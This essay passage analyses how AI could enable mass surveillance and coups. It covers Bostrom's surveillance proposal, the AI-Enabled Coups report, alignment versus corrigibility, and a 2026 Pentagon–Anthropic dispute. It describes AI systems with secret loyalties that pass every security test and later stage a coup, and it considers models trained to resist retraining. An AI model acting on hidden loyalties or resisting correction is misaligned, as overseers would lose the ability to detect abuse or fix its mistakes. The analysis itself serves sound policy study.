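Limits on AI models would not be enough in a world with a Type-1 vulnerability, where ordinary people can easily cause mass destruction. For such a world, Bostrom considers preventive policing, in which states monitor people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack.

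He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, which has microphones and cameras that point in many directions. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and staff watch the officers for abuse.

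This system could catch someone who uses an open-weight model at home, because the cameras would record the screen.

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year, out of world output of roughly $120 trillion. At that price, he thinks the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

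Much of his argument is about timing, since such a system would take many years to build, but the warning before a new danger might last only hours or days. States might therefore have to build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. They would also need a way to compel reluctant countries to take part, since a pandemic could start in a single unmonitored country.

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one considerable reason for more surveillance, which people have to weigh against the other reasons for and against it. He does not say that anyone should build such a system. His paper contains "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because, he explains, they are already well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that he thinks the objections are weak.

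### Objections to watching everyone

One objection to surveillance is that governments could abuse it. Bostrom wants a system that suppresses only what nearly everyone opposes, such as destroying a city. But a camera that can recognise bomb-making can also recognise a banned book or an opposition meeting. Only rules would limit its use, and a new government could change them. Bostrom calls a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that even cameras activated only by warrant, and used lawfully for years, could later become "too potent a tool of control".

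The system would also make mistakes. Bostrom expects that, after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean about 820,000 innocent prisoners worldwide. Even this limit would be hard to meet. The system could wrongly imprison only one innocent person in 10,000 each year, so if it judged everyone once a day and its errors were independent, it could make only one such mistake in about 3.65 million judgements.

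Surveillance could also entrench bad governments, because people who want to overthrow a dictator have to meet and plan without the dictator's knowledge. Bostrom raises a worse version of this problem, in which a harmful ideology takes over a world government and no other country is left to show that a better system is possible.

People would dissent less even if the government never arrested anyone for it. Bostrom notes that people who believe everything is on the record may become more guarded and conventional. Many opinions that are now widely accepted began among small groups that most people disliked. Campaigners for gay rights, for example, often had to meet in private because their neighbours, employers and police were hostile.

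Bostrom suggests reducing these dangers with "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to approve the system before it could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more oppressive one built in panic after an attack. That argument works only if the careful system's safeguards survive the panic, because a frightened government that removed them would already have a complete system to use.

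His case also depends on a danger that the evidence on AI has not established. No trial has shown that AI lets ordinary people cause a pandemic. DNA screening or cleaner indoor air would reduce that risk without putting cameras in anyone's home.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the main account of how people who control advanced AI could use it to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup this way, including in an established democracy.

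Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people. Bostrom notes that the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. But their coup collapsed within days, partly because troops did not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would not need that cooperation.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

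- A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone.
- The head of an AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
- A few officials or executives have exclusive access to AI that far exceeds human ability in hacking, weapons development, strategy or persuasion, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

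Measures against misuse contribute most to the concentration of power when they create exclusive access. When a developer withholds a model from the public, its own staff may still use it, as Anthropic's staff did with the unreleased Model 2. The company had safety reasons for withholding the model, and this is not evidence of bad intent. But if the gap between internal and public models grew from months to years, outsiders would find it much harder to notice or resist abuse.

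No one has staged a coup of this kind, and the account mostly concerns AI more capable than today's. An army needs vehicles, weapons and repairs, so replacing soldiers will probably take longer than replacing office workers. The mechanism is still plausible, because it requires only that AI do the work of people who can now refuse a leader's orders. It supports Amodei's judgement that the seizure of power is a greater danger than destruction by small groups, though nobody has measured either probability.

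### Does more obedient AI increase misuse?

Coup plotters and terrorists need AI that does what it is told. Plotters, for example, could not carry out a long plan with a system they could not steer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build their argument about AGI on this point. By AGI they mean a hypothetical AI that is better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. If it pursues goals of its own, it might take power from humanity, but if it reliably pursues the goals of the people in charge of it, those people gain enormous power and may misuse it.

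Alignment can be static or dynamic. A system with static alignment shares its operators' present goals, but may not follow the operators if they change their minds. A system with dynamic alignment keeps adopting whatever goals its operators have. Dynamic alignment reduces the risk that AI will drift away from human control, but it also makes the system more useful to an operator who turns to crime or tyranny.

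Whether better alignment makes misuse more likely therefore depends on whom the model obeys.

| How developers train the model | Harmful customer | Harmful developer or official |
|---|---|---|
| To follow whoever gives the instructions | More dangerous | More dangerous |
| To put the developer's rules above customers' wishes | Less dangerous, unless the customer finds a jailbreak | Little protection, because the developer can change the rules |
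| To refuse certain acts whoever asks, and to resist retraining | Less dangerous | Less dangerous, but people may be unable to correct its mistakes |

The argument is only partly right for customers of a closed model. Training that makes a model helpful also makes it more helpful to criminals, but developers use the same techniques to teach it to refuse. Refusal training made a difference in the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark, where the two models with their refusals removed complied far more often than the average model.

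The argument is much stronger for people who can retrain the model. They include its developers, a government that can give those developers orders, anyone who steals the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Better techniques for shaping a model's goals help all of them.

In principle, developers could escape the trade-off by aligning a system with everyone whose interests count morally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this but note that someone might still retrain the system to serve a narrower group. An AI that firmly resisted misuse might prevent that, but many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning people can correct or redirect it. The corrigibility that lets a good operator fix a dangerous mistake also lets a bad one give the system a new purpose.

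None of this is a reason to leave AI misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, and above all better governance. They suggest that independent risk assessments, less frantic competition between developers and checks on customers' identities could reduce both misuse and misalignment. Identity checks may well do so, but they also give companies and governments more information about the public, which could concentrate power.

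### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the American government and Anthropic fought over whether a developer may limit what a government does with its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In July 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of these restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without a person making the decision.

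On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

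Both sides had a serious argument about power. Hegseth said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can an elected government. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier whose AI is critical to a military mission should not keep control over lawful uses of it. Amodei replied that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still threaten democracy. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

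Courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

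The judges also differed over what made Claude a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of that kind. It also dropped its claim that Anthropic had hidden access to deployed systems. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust the company. A government's fear that a supplier might sabotage its AI is much like the worry Davidson and his co-authors have about secret loyalties, but Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would commit such sabotage.

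On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

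The dispute may make Anthropic's control over Claude sound greater than it was. The company's two bans existed only in the contract. It could not enforce them with software or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon could also buy from developers that set no such limits. Unless every capable supplier refuses, a government can therefore carry out its plans without the company that did.

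In June, less than four months after its ultimatum demanding fewer limits on its own use of Anthropic's models, the same government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users of Fable 5. Giving governments control over access would therefore leave open the question of who restrains the governments.

### Can the same measures reduce both dangers?

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin warns that different kinds of misuse may require "seemingly contradictory approaches". Martin's example is the conflict between stopping rogue actors and preventing surveillance from expanding beyond its original purpose. In one of the report's scenarios, a state introduces surveillance that really is necessary to stop dangerous uses of AI, but the surveillance becomes permanent.

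Martin considers a stable worldwide dictatorship unlikely but very harmful if it happened, and ranks war as the biggest threat. The report describes its scores as initial judgements, so they are a weak guide to which danger deserves priority, but the contradiction does not depend on them.

Some measures avoid it better than others.

| Measure | Effect on harmful actors | Effect on people who control AI | Main weakness |
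|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow restrictions | Deny them a few very dangerous abilities | Add little to their power | Some abilities, such as hacking, are hard to separate from useful ones |
| Outside audit | Reveals weak safeguards | Can reveal abuse or secret loyalties | Auditors may lack access or independence |
| Shared control | Keeps restrictions in place | Stops one person from acting alone | Decisions are slower, and members may collude |
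| Wide access for defenders | Speeds up repairs, but some access may leak | Makes their advantage smaller | Someone has to choose the defenders |
| Resilience | Makes attacks fail or do less damage | Gives them no new control over users | It is slow, and only some of it helps against a coup |

Narrow restrictions are the easiest to defend. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials, checking customers of biotechnology suppliers and screening staff in certain laboratories. These measures cover only some dangers, but they create records about a small group of people and a specific risk. A rule against helping with pathogens also barely restricts citizens who want to criticise the government.

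An outside audit has to cover how the developer itself uses its models, as well as how its customers use them. Davidson and his co-authors want auditors to look for secret loyalties, and they want AI projects to enforce rules against using their systems for a coup. An agency that reports only to the president would be a poor judge of whether the president was misusing AI. Legislators, courts or foreign partners could help if they had enough access and technical staff.

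Sharing control of a dangerous system can make abuse much less likely if the people who share it are independent. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the system. If any three can unlock it, the chance that enough of them would agree to abuse it is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. Requiring all five would cut the chance to one in 100,000, but it would also make the system harder to use in a real emergency. If each keyholder is available 90% of the time, all five will be available only 59% of the time, while at least three will be available 99% of the time. A three-out-of-five rule looks sensible, but these figures don't hold if one leader appoints all five keyholders or can threaten them.

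Giving many defenders access to a model, for example through trusted access programmes, makes access less exclusive without publishing the model's weights. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, which could include the courts, legislators and watchdogs that have to detect abuses of power. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one disloyal system cannot control them all. Having several suppliers protects a government against a treacherous developer, but as the Pentagon dispute shows, it also makes it easier for the government to replace a developer that refuses its demands.

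Resilience requires the least trust, because nobody has to decide who may use AI. It also weakens the case for mass surveillance by making attacks less likely to succeed. Some resilience measures would also help against a coup. Secure military networks are harder for a plotter to take over, and paper ballots let officials recount an election after electronic tampering. But clean air and DNA screening would not stop a president with a loyal robot army. Societies that rely on resilience against terrorists therefore still need independent courts, divided command of the armed forces and people who can refuse orders.
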